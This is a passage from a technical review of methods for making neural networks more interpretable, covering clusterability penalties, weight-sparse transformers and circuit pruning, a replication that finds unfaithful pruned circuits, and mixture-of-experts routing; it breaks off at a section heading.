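With four clusters, three quarters of the links run between clusters, but after training they hold only 3.4% of the squared weight. A typical link inside a cluster is then about nine times as large as a typical link between clusters. If all the inputs to a layer vary independently and by the same amount, C is the share of the variance in the neurons' sums that comes from their own cluster. When C is 0.966, the signal from the other three clusters is still about a fifth as strong as the signal from a neuron's own cluster, because the many weak links add up. This disturbance is small for most purposes, but it could matter for a neuron whose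 sum is close to zero.

C can also rise without changing what the network computes, because ReLU neurons can be rescaled. Suppose one neuron has a single incoming weight of 1, from its own cluster, and another has two incoming weights of 1, one from each cluster. C is 2/3. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises C to 101/102, or 0.99, although the second neuron still gets half its input from the other cluster. Nothing suggests that training raised C this way on a large scale, but a high C alone can't rule it out. Rescaling doesn't affect tests that switch clusters off.

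The divided part of the network is sometimes very small. In the CIFAR-10 network, the penalty applied to one layer of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, about 1.5% of the total. Each cluster has 16 neurons that take input from 16 neurons in the previous layer, and each of those can depend on the whole image. The output layer takes input from all four clusters. In GPT-2, the researchers divided MLP matrices but not the attention layers, so information could cross between clusters from one layer to the next. These modules are separate only within a single matrix, so they are much less independent than the subsystems that make modularity attractive.

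The clustered image networks performed about as well as the ordinary ones. In GPT-2, Golechha and colleagues trained each layer's MLP matrices for separation between clusters until C stopped improving or performance began to drop. In every layer except the first, the matrix leading into the MLP could be separated further than the matrix leading out of it.

The addition network was the most modular, solving its task with every weight matrix completely divided. The frequencies in its number representations looked very similar to those Nanda and colleagues found in an ordinary network in 2023, which suggests that it learned the same algorithm. This is encouraging if the goal is to learn about ordinary networks from modular ones, although similar input representations don't guarantee that the later steps are the same.

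### Separate clusters that did not specialise

The early evidence for specialisation came from switching clusters on and off in the CIFAR-10 network. Besides the cluster that recognised trucks, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer. Another worked well for ships and also helped with airplanes and birds. Golechha and colleagues noted that all three have a pointed front end, but they also tend to appear against blue backgrounds, as in the airplane experiment of Csordás and colleagues. No test distinguished the two explanations, so we know roughly which classes this cluster helps with but not which feature it detects.

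These results had two weaknesses. First, the class-by-class tests in the 2024 and February 2025 versions covered only the clustered network. In an ordinary network with 64 neurons in a layer, any 16 of them will probably matter more for some classes than for others, so the tests also needed a control: an ordinary network divided in the same way. Second, the accuracy was above 95% for every class, far higher than a network with one convolutional layer normally achieves on new photographs. It was probably measured on the training pictures, in which case some of what the clusters do may be memorisation.

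The February version says that the clusters "make the model more interpretable by producing specialized clusters". The July version reports that the clusters were no more specialised by task than those of ordinary models, and concludes that the interpretability benefits the team had "expected" did not appear. On 26 July 2025, the day after the revision came out, Golechha and colleagues withdrew the 2024 paper from the preprint server, with a notice that gives no reason.

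The language-model results already pointed towards the later conclusion. For each text that the fine-tuned GPT-2 handled correctly, the researchers kept only one cluster on at a time and recorded whether the answer was still right. The main text of the February version treats the resulting numbers as how many clusters each text needs. By that reading, most texts need only one or two clusters in the modular model, while many need three or four in the ordinary one, which would suggest specialisation.

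However, according to an appendix, the researchers counted the clusters that fail on their own. A count of one then means that the other three clusters can each handle the text alone. In a specialised model, one cluster would succeed and three would fail. No single cluster was sufficient in about 30% of cases in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular model. If the appendix is right, the modular model's clusters were largely redundant.

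Even that may overstate what the clusters contribute. A transformer's residual stream carries earlier results past the clusters that the test switches off, so the model can get a text right with one cluster on even if that cluster contributed nothing. A test with all four clusters off would show how well the model does without them.

C doesn't reward specialisation, so the lack of it isn't very surprising. Four copies of the same computation get the same score as four clusters that each do a different task. Whether a network specialises therefore depends on which solution gradient descent reaches most easily. Béna and Goodman found that only extreme separation reliably produces specialised function, which suggests that even a C of 0.97 may not be enough, particularly when each cluster receives the entire input.

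### Smaller circuits

The more favourable result concerns circuit size. To find the circuit for a label such as "ship", the researchers used an automated procedure called ACDC, which repeatedly removes links that contribute little to recognising ships. The effective circuit size is the fraction of the network's parameters that remain. A circuit with 1,357 of the CIFAR-10 network's 271,424 parameters would have an effective size of 0.005.

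On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average than the clustered network's, with a range of 33% to 90% across the ten labels. The clustered circuits were therefore about 38% smaller (1/1.6125 ≈ 0.62). On MNIST, the ordinary network's circuits had 8% to 68% more parameters. The ten values that Golechha and colleagues plot average about 38%, which makes the clustered circuits about 27% smaller.

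The 2024 paper and the 2025 study both report 61.25%, even though the later one describes a different way of choosing clusters. They should therefore count as one piece of evidence on this point. The figure is also less precise than it looks. All ten CIFAR-10 differences match ratios of small whole numbers, such as 13/8 and 14/9, so the circuit sizes were probably rounded quite coarsely. Neither the 2024 paper nor the February version reports how much the sizes vary between training runs.

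Having fewer strong links could make a clustered network's circuits smaller, but Golechha and colleagues argue that this can't account for a 61.25% difference in circuit size, because clustering removes only 1,024 links among 271,424 parameters, less than 0.4%.

This argument compares the removed links with the wrong total. In the chart of the CIFAR-10 results, no circuit takes up more than 1% of the network, or about 2,700 parameters. Making a circuit of that size 38% smaller saves about 1,030 parameters, which is almost exactly the number of links that clustering is supposed to remove. That count also seems too low. Four clusters of 16 neurons in a 64 by 64 layer have 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 links inside them and 3,072 between them. The penalty suppresses the links between clusters, and there are more of those than there are parameters in any of the circuits.

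So the missing links could explain the whole difference, but they may not. If a circuit's parameters were spread evenly over the network, only about 1% of them would be links between clusters, and the researchers would be right. But pruning may keep a much larger share of a small late layer than of the first fully connected layer, which contains most of the network's parameters and takes thousands of values from the picture as input.

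Modularity could also make a circuit smaller in a more useful way. If a label depends on one cluster, its circuit can leave out 48 of the 64 neurons in the previous layer, along with the thousands of weights leading into each of them. A researcher would then have less to study. Counting the surviving parameters layer by layer would show whether circuits shrink for this reason or only because the links between clusters are missing. A good control would be an ordinary network with 3,072 randomly chosen links missing from the same layer. If its circuits shrank just as much, the benefit would come from having fewer links, not from the division into clusters.

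Golechha and colleagues use circuit size as a proxy for interpretability. Shrinking a circuit from 1,900 parameters to 1,180 reduces the computation needed to search it, but the circuit is still much too large for a person to read, even if it describes what the original network does. Size matters to a reader mainly when a circuit is nearly small enough to understand.

### Counting regions and features

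Golechha and colleagues also make two theoretical arguments that modular layers are simpler. One is based on the number of linear regions, the parts of the input space within which the network's output is a single linear function of its input. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and the linear function stays the same as long as no neuron switches, so each region has its own pattern of active neurons. A layer of n neurons has at most 2ⁿ patterns. For a layer divided into blocks, Golechha and colleagues add up the number of patterns in each block, which gives a far smaller total.

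But when blocks are independent, their numbers of patterns multiply. Suppose one block has two neurons, one active when x₁ is positive and the other when x₂ is positive, and a second block has two neurons that depend on x₃ and x₄ in the same way. Each block has four patterns, and any pattern in one can occur with any pattern in the other, so the layer has 4 × 4 = 16 patterns, not 4 + 4 = 8. An undivided layer of four neurons can't have more than 16 either, so dividing the layer has not made its function simpler by this measure.

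Division can reduce the number of regions when a layer has fewer inputs than neurons. With two inputs and four neurons, each neuron's boundary is a line in a plane, and four lines can divide a plane into at most 11 regions. If two neurons see only the first input and two see only the second, the lines form a grid with 9 regions, which is a modest reduction and still more than the 8 that addition would give.

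The sum is a valid count of the cases to check if a researcher studies each module alone. With 64 neurons in four isolated blocks of 16, each block has at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns, so there are at most 262,144 to check across the four blocks. The whole layer can produce as many patterns as the product of the four counts, which is up to 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Studying the blocks alone is enough only if their results combine in a simple way. They would in the CIFAR-10 network if no links between clusters remained, because the score for each class is a sum of one contribution from each cluster. If another nonlinear layer mixed the clusters, the number of combinations would matter again.

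The other argument concerns superposition, in which features share neurons. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a space with n dimensions has room for about e^(ε²n/8) directions that are nearly at right angles, where ε is the accepted distortion. The number of possible features therefore grows exponentially with the size of the layer. Golechha and colleagues again replace the exponential for the whole layer with a sum over the blocks. They expect this to make the search for features exponentially easier for sparse autoencoders, which look for such directions.

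This sum is correct if every feature lies within a single block. The penalty does not ensure this, because a later layer without clusters can read a direction that runs across several blocks. The benefit also depends heavily on the size of the layer. For the 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small, with ε at 0.5, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁴¹ directions for the whole layer and about 10¹¹ for four blocks, which still leaves plenty of room for superposition. For a layer of 64 neurons, the formula gives about 7 directions whether or not the layer is divided. The lemma guarantees only a minimum, and this one is uninformative because 64 dimensions have room for 64 directions at right angles, so the lemma is useful only for large layers.

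### Letting the network choose its clusters

Fixed blocks of equal size may suit a task badly. In the arithmetic networks of Csordás and colleagues, for example, multiplication needed far more weights than addition. Filan and colleagues had already tried a penalty that lets the clusters form during training. It uses the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian L, the matrix used in spectral clustering. A graph with k disconnected pieces has exactly k eigenvalues equal to zero, and if the k-th smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the graph is easy to divide into k groups. Eigenvalues have a gradient with respect to the weights, so training can reduce them.

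The penalty applied to the second, third and fourth eigenvalues. The networks had three hidden layers of 64 neurons and classified digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. Each row of the table shows an average over ten networks.

| Penalty | Pruning | n-cut (low is separate) | n-cut of shuffled copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
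| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered the n-cut with and without pruning. Without pruning, the penalised networks were harder to divide than their shuffled copies, so the improvement came from the sizes of the weights, not their arrangement. With pruning, the arrangement improved, and the n-cut gap between the networks and their shuffled copies grew from 0.32 to 0.80. The error rate of the pruned networks rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, though Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. The n-cuts may understate how well the penalty separated the networks into parts, because they were measured for 12 clusters and the penalty encouraged at most four.

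The eigenvalue penalty has its own loophole, since a network can lower the eigenvalues by disconnecting a few unimportant neurons. However, Filan and colleagues normalised the weights to make the clusterability meaningful, and Golechha and colleagues don't mention doing this for C. Filan and colleagues tested their penalty only on small networks because it was slow, though they later found that a coding problem had caused much of the slowness.

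Their other method changes only the starting weights. It randomly gives each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplies weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. Because one link in ten joins neurons with the same tag, the average size of a weight stays the same (0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1). But C between hidden layers rises from its chance level of 0.1 to about 0.87 before training begins. Training then proceeds as usual, with no penalty.

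Fully connected networks that started out modular kept some of that modularity through training. They were easier to divide than networks with ordinary starting weights, especially after pruning, and just as accurate. This fits the idea that ordinary training doesn't favor either modular or mixed solutions, so little would push a modular network to change.

In convolutional networks the head start made much less difference. The test was weaker there, because Filan and colleagues multiplied the weights between tags by 0.8 instead of 0.6, which gives a starting C of only about 0.58. The later success on CIFAR-10 is compatible with this result, because Filan and colleagues measured separation between convolutional channels and left out the fully connected layers at the end of the network, while Golechha and colleagues divided one of those final layers in their network.

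## Training with very few connections

A developer can also allow a network very few connections but let them run anywhere, with no fixed clusters or layout. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI with as few as one nonzero weight in 1,000. After training, an algorithm searches for the neurons and weights that a given behaviour needs. A few of the resulting circuits are small enough to read in full, and the researchers used one to predict a mistake that the model then made. However, a replication found that this kind of search can also return small, easy-to-read circuits that misrepresent the model.

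### Deleting weights during training

Training starts with a dense transformer. After each update, the method keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, and that fraction usually shrinks over the first half of training until it reaches the target. Unlike an L1 penalty, a limit on the number of non-zero weights (the L0 norm) doesn't push the remaining weights towards zero.

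Suppose a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and can keep only two. The method sets 0.3 and 0.1 to zero. A deleted weight can come back, because the optimiser still calculates an update for it. But it starts from zero at every step, so a single update has to make it larger in magnitude than the smallest weight kept. This is probably one reason why tightening the limit slowly helps. Gao and colleagues think their method could explore different patterns of connections more efficiently.

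The limit also covers the biases and the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the model. A milder rule sets three quarters of the activations to zero at each point inside the layers. One part, a table that predicts each token from the one before it, stays dense because its meaning is obvious and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, called channels. They were trained on Python code written by other language models.

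Superposition uses up more of the limited number of connections, because a neuron needs only one weight to read a concept from a single channel but ten if the concept is spread over ten channels.

Clusterability doesn't limit the number of weights in this way. Even if the clusters in Golechha and colleagues' image classifier were perfectly separated, a person studying one of them would have to consider 256 weights, any of which might matter. Keeping one weight in 100 instead would leave about 41 in the whole layer, few enough to list. But those 41 could connect any of the neurons, and the training doesn't reward keeping functions separate. Sparsity therefore doesn't guarantee that a network contains modules. Gao and colleagues investigate whether it does by counting all the connections of a circuit's components, including those the circuit doesn't use.

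### Pruning the model for one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens in Python code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to choose what follows a variable name based on whether the variable is a set or a string, and the only clue is the earlier line that created the variable.

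They searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each task. The nodes of a circuit are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. The edges are the non-zero weights between these nodes. For example, a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

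The algorithm gives every node a switch. Switching a node off replaces its value with its average over the training data (mean ablation). The algorithm adjusts the switches to lower a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. An on-or-off switch has no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. Gao and colleagues ran the search 256 times for each model and task to find good settings.

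At any given target loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. They were sufficient for the task and also necessary, since performance collapsed when the researchers ablated only the circuit.

The main measure of circuit size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models. If a circuit keeps 20 nodes on each side of a dense matrix, it has 400 edges. In a matrix with one non-zero weight in 100, the same number of nodes would have about four edges by chance. So the edge count could fall even if the task involved just as many neurons. A reader still benefits, because there are fewer connections to explain. But the replication is better evidence that sparse training concentrates a task in fewer neurons, because it counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most comparisons.

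Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but a worse pretraining loss. Making it wider with the same number of non-zero weights improved both, because the same number of connections could be arranged in more ways and each neuron had fewer of them. However, greater sparsity did not improve every measure of interpretability. Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce every node in a circuit to an on-off signal, which would make nodes easier to describe. For models of the same total size, this generally worked better with more non-zero weights.

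### Three circuits worked out by hand

Gao and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
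2. In a later layer, an attention head looks for the token that the first neuron marked, and copies the output of the second neuron to the end of the text. A positive value leads to a double closing mark and a negative value to a single one.

An attention head scores each earlier token by multiplying a query from the current token by a key from the earlier one. It then takes a weighted average of the tokens' values, where each weight is proportional to e raised to the score. In this circuit, the quote detector supplies the key, the quote classifier supplies the value, and the query is constant. If the score is 5 for the opening mark and 0 for 19 other tokens, the mark gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 19), or 89% of the attention. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for everything else, the head outputs +0.89 or −0.89.

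The circuit's four main components are the two neurons, the key channel and the value channel. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. In a dense model of the same width, one neuron would have 2,048 incoming weights. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace this circuit by following its edges, without knowing the task in advance. By that standard it is nearly a module, although some of its nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

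The second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. Three channels mark each opening bracket, and an attention head averages these marks over all the tokens so far to get a measure of nesting depth. A second head compares this average with a threshold and outputs two closing brackets if the average is above it.

An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A flat list with one opening bracket among 20 tokens has an average of 0.05, and a nested list of the same length with two has 0.10, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should mistake it for a flat one. A stray opening bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake by raising the average to 0.10.

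Gao and colleagues tested and confirmed both predictions. The complete model, before any pruning, failed on long nested lists, and its failures varied with the strength of the depth signal. These results are some of the best evidence for any circuit discussed so far, because a description derived from one set of inputs correctly predicted surprising behaviour on another. The attack using long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability. They may fail for the same reason, but the attack's success doesn't prove that they use the same mechanism.

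The bracket counter is much less separate from the rest of the network than the string circuit. A minimal version has seven nodes and four edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers left out of the description add another 1,217. To reach the minimal version, they removed some components by hand, which they argue were redundant, and rescaled others to compensate. In one case, replacing the removed signal with a multiple of the one they kept still increased the loss by about 18% as much as deleting it did, so the description is slightly simpler than the model.

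The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name onto the token that shows its type, and a later head uses the name to find that token and copy the type to the end of the text. The circuit uses seven attention channels, which have 100 edges in total. Gao and colleagues call it partially interpretable and doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

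### Circuits that misdescribe the model

A pruned circuit is faithful if it does the task in the same way as the full model. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test than mean ablation. Causal scrubbing has two conditions. First, swapping two activations should make no difference if they mean the same thing under the proposed explanation. Second, if a node is irrelevant under that explanation, replacing its activation with its value on any other input should make no difference. Mean ablation replaces the activation only with its average. In early experiments, the second condition alone was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

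In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work on models trained on simple English stories. The first task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the text, the second was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and the third was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but four further tests raised doubts about them.

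One test used a nonsense task in which the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A good model of English would not follow this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary version of the task took about 10 nodes. The larger size is mildly reassuring, but if pruning can produce behaviour the model doesn't have, it can also give a false account of how the model's real behaviour works.

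Another circuit left out a step that the model relies on. In the full model, an attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes for this head, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it keeps only value nodes that are active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. Someone who read the circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name.

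Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned circuit and the full model. One was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full model. Another separated questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Labels based on these nodes' activations in the pruned circuit would be wrong for the full model, which is the one people want to understand.

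The last test compared how the circuits and the model generalise. In the task with two names, the search used only sentences with one male and one female name. A model can choose the right pronoun in these sentences by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both names have the same gender, only the first method works. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it must mostly use the first method. The researcher ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 returned a circuit that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, so runs that differed only in their starting points could produce opposite explanations of the same model.

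### A loophole in layer normalisation

Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, which divides the numbers in the residual stream by their overall size. Suppose the nodes in the full model together contribute 5 in the direction of the right answer and 12 at right angles to it. The overall size is √(5² + 12²) = 13, so normalisation reduces the contribution towards the right answer to 5/13, or about 0.38. Suppose pruning keeps a few nodes that contribute only 0.5 and 1.2. The overall size falls to 1.3, and the normalised contribution is again about 0.38. The pruned model appears to match the full model with a tenth of the signal because normalisation has amplified that signal ten times more.

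We can close the loophole by recording the original scale and using it in the pruned model. In the example, we would divide by 13 again, and the right answer would get only 0.04. In the replication, freezing the scale made the circuits much larger. For the task with two names, this change improved generalisation in the larger of two models but reduced it in the smaller one.

Researchers who work on parameter decomposition have seen similar problems in their own pruned graphs. The search can also treat two important nodes as irrelevant if their effects cancel. The suggested remedy is to switch off random or especially damaging subsets of the nodes outside the circuit and require the right answer every time, as Bushnaq and colleagues do with their parameter components. The adversary that looks for damaging subsets needs limits, or it can exploit random noise to break a faithful circuit. One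 solution is to make it choose a single subset for a whole batch of inputs.

The replication's results count against the pruning method, and its author says they have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is promising. They also don't refute the three circuits that Gao and colleagues worked out by hand. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation for those circuits, while the replication mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits. The replication's author suspects in hindsight that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it took about 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name. The bracket-counting circuit also correctly predicted what the full model would do on new inputs, a test that the unfaithful circuits failed. The claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller is more open to doubt, because nobody has yet repeated the comparison with a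 pruning method that guarantees faithful circuits.

### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this kind of pruning by testing descriptions with only one weight removed at a time. Each removal changes so little that normalisation and cancellation can hardly distort the result. The test also covers the general text a model processes rather than a few chosen tasks.

They compared four models and counted a weight as robustly interpretable only if its description passed reliably on text not used to write it.

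| Model | Type | Sampled non-zero weights that are robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| Python model of Gao and colleagues | Sparse | 15% |
| Story model from the replication | Sparse | 9.6% |
| Story model from the replication | Dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | Dense | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training set. Sparse training made a weight in these models about six times as likely to have a reliable description.

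The abstract of *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* gives a higher figure for the sparse models, 12 to 31%. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, apparently another version of the same study, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. Its figures match the share of weights that passed on a single sample of new text. The robust figures come from a stricter test with ten samples, which removes weights that passed by luck. The 12 to 31% range is also higher than the robust results, so it presumably comes from a more lenient test too.

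A weight's score depends much more on the choice of sample in dense models than in sparse ones. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each weight on the ten samples, about 85 to 90% of the variation between weights was stable from sample to sample in the sparse models, compared with only 47% in the dense Pythia-70m. The test's pass rates also depend on which language model writes the descriptions. On a more lenient version of the test, switching between four language models changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, with stronger models finding more descriptions, but the sparse models had higher rates with all four.

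Examining a neuron's individual weights can show distinctions that a single label for the neuron leaves out. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers. It has nine non-zero input weights, and different weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. In the sparse story model, a neuron that responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered" has 86 non-zero input weights. Among the 20 with the largest effects, some raise its activation for verbs of speech, while others lower it for verbs of thought, such as "believed".

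Some weights fail the test only because the descriptions are too limited. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. A description that uses only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When the description could also use up to eight previous tokens, the score rose to 0.83, above the pass mark of 0.75. A weight that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence would still fail.

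The choice of text may also lower the result for the Python model. Its training data isn't public, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used a large collection of ordinary Python code. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, has published labels for the same model's neurons and channels. Neuronpedia's developers found that ordinary code contains comments and names the model never saw in training, which made the strongest activations uninterpretable. They got clearer results after simplifying the code.

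Even so, about 85% of the sampled non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most weights in a sparse model are zero and therefore trivial to interpret, so the great majority of its parameters have an explanation. This is correct, but only the non-zero weights contribute to the model's output. Many of the unexplained weights have such small effects that noise dominates their scores, so they may matter less than their number suggests.

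### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

People mostly use dense models, and a sparse model trained from scratch may not work the same way. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model to imitate a dense model layer by layer. They added a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge is a pair of simple maps that translate activations from the dense model to the sparse one and back. Training rewards accurate translation, and it also rewards hybrids that work well, where one model runs up to some layer and the other runs the remaining layers.

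They tested the result by editing the dense model through the bridge. In the sparse model's string-closing circuit, they found a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark, calculated the change that would make the channel indicate a single mark, and translated this change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second edit, concerning whether a line of code should end with a colon, moved the dense model in the intended direction, but less strongly.

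These edits show that the dense model uses information that the sparse channel also carries, but not that both models compute it in the same way. The bridges match activations between layers, so each layer could still work differently inside. The hybrids used in training switch models only once, so they don't test arbitrary mixtures of dense and sparse layers. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and both edits involve one small dense model with four layers.

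Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model's own weights. They replace a weight matrix W with a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from some inputs and writes to some outputs. Two sparse matrices can sometimes reproduce a dense one exactly. For example, a 4 by 4 matrix of ones has 16 non-zero weights, but a single unit can do the same computation with eight by adding the four inputs and sending the sum to all four outputs. In general, the product of A and B only approximates the dense matrix. The method therefore fits A and B to activations from a small sample of text, so that the errors fall mainly on inputs the model rarely receives.

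Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time with a sparse decomposition, in GPT-2 small and in several Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They compared this method with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, and with a form of parameter decomposition. At equal accuracy, sparse decomposition needed fewer edges to preserve or destroy a behaviour, and fitting it took less than 1% as much data. Exact factorisations into dense matrices needed more edges, so the advantage doesn't come from splitting the matrix alone.

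The units are still far from readable. An audit of one kind of MLP matrix in GPT-2 small covered 9,208 units in 12 layers, or about 767 per matrix. If the single-matrix experiments used a similar number, then at 50% sparsity each unit has about 1,500 connections on average, compared with nine in the entire string-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues. In a circuit for comparing numbers, Yan and colleagues found that four of the six highly ranked units they examined had plausible links to numbers, quantities or measurements.

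They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The combined errors gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the non-zero values reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a model trained to be sparse from the start. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting GPT-2's original training text, and the sparse training used 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, the circuits in the sparsely trained model also failed the test of necessity, because removing them did almost no harm.

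Yan and colleagues compared their method with a mildly sparse baseline that they trained themselves, so the result has little bearing on the models of Gao and colleagues. The baseline kept about one weight in three, rather than as few as one in 1,000, and had no limit on activations. Yan and colleagues also warn that the units aren't unique, since another sample of text or another starting point could give a different set. Two researchers could therefore extract different circuits from the same matrix, and both circuits could pass the same tests.

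### Cost and scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits designed for dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect that better software would narrow the gap but that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. They rule out using the method to build interpretable frontier models or to explain existing ones completely.

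Model size is a problem even when there is enough money. Gao and colleagues could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still includes this limit, as does *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability. The test by Yan and colleagues on a 27-billion-parameter model doesn't remove the limit, because it covered only one matrix.

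Complex behaviour may also need circuits that nobody can read. In a comment on leogao's announcement of the work, *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. These would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect extremely large circuits to need automated analysis, and acknowledge that some abilities may have no simple description.

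They suggest two ways to use the method despite its inefficiency. One is to build a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, and look for patterns that recur in dense models. The other is to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, instead of on everything the dense model can do.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, which made interpretability part of the training objective without relying on sparse weights. The company reports that with this approach, internal representations line up better with human concepts as models grow. The model's explanations link an output to parts of the prompt, named concepts and training data. They can show a user which concept contributed to an answer, but they are coarser than a circuit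 of individual weights and wouldn't by themselves show that a model counts brackets by taking an average.

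## Routing inputs and training updates to separate parts

The training methods described so far change a network's connections, but training still determines what each part does. A developer can also divide the network in advance and control which parts process each input, as in mixture-of-experts models. Many large language models use this design because it saves computing power. Gradient routing, a method from 2024, instead controls which parts learn from each training example.

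### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron helps to process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The router gives each expert a score based on the token's activations x, and converts the scores r(x) into probabilities that add up to 1:

p = softmax(r(x))

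The layer then runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is

y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

With four experts, k = 2 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the output is 0.5E₁(x) + 0.3E₂(x), and the other two experts don't run. Some models rescale the chosen experts' probabilities to add up to 1, and some have shared experts that process every token.

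Routers tend to send almost everything to a few favourite experts, so developers usually add a load-balancing loss:

L_LB = n Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is its average probability. With four experts and one expert per token, perfectly even use gives a loss of 1, while sending every token to the same expert with probability 1 gives 4.

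An expert's own weights are usually dense, so these models are not weight-sparse. They save computation by leaving most experts idle.

Experts are separate by construction, but any group of hidden neurons in an ordinary MLP layer could also count as separate, because the neurons aren't connected to each other and their outputs are added together. With routing, an expert is also guaranteed to contribute nothing to a token unless the router chose it, so someone explaining how the model handled that token can ignore the experts that weren't chosen. But all the experts in a layer read from and write to the same residual stream. In six models, *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) found about as much variation within a single expert's subspace as separation between experts.

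Nothing in this design gives an expert a function that people can describe, because training rewards only accurate predictions and even use of the experts. A router that assigned tokens at random would keep the experts just as separate, but each expert would have to learn a little of everything. Trained routers group inputs more systematically, but *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that we shouldn't expect these groups to match human categories unless the routers are explicitly trained to produce such groups.

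### Topics, tokens or tasks

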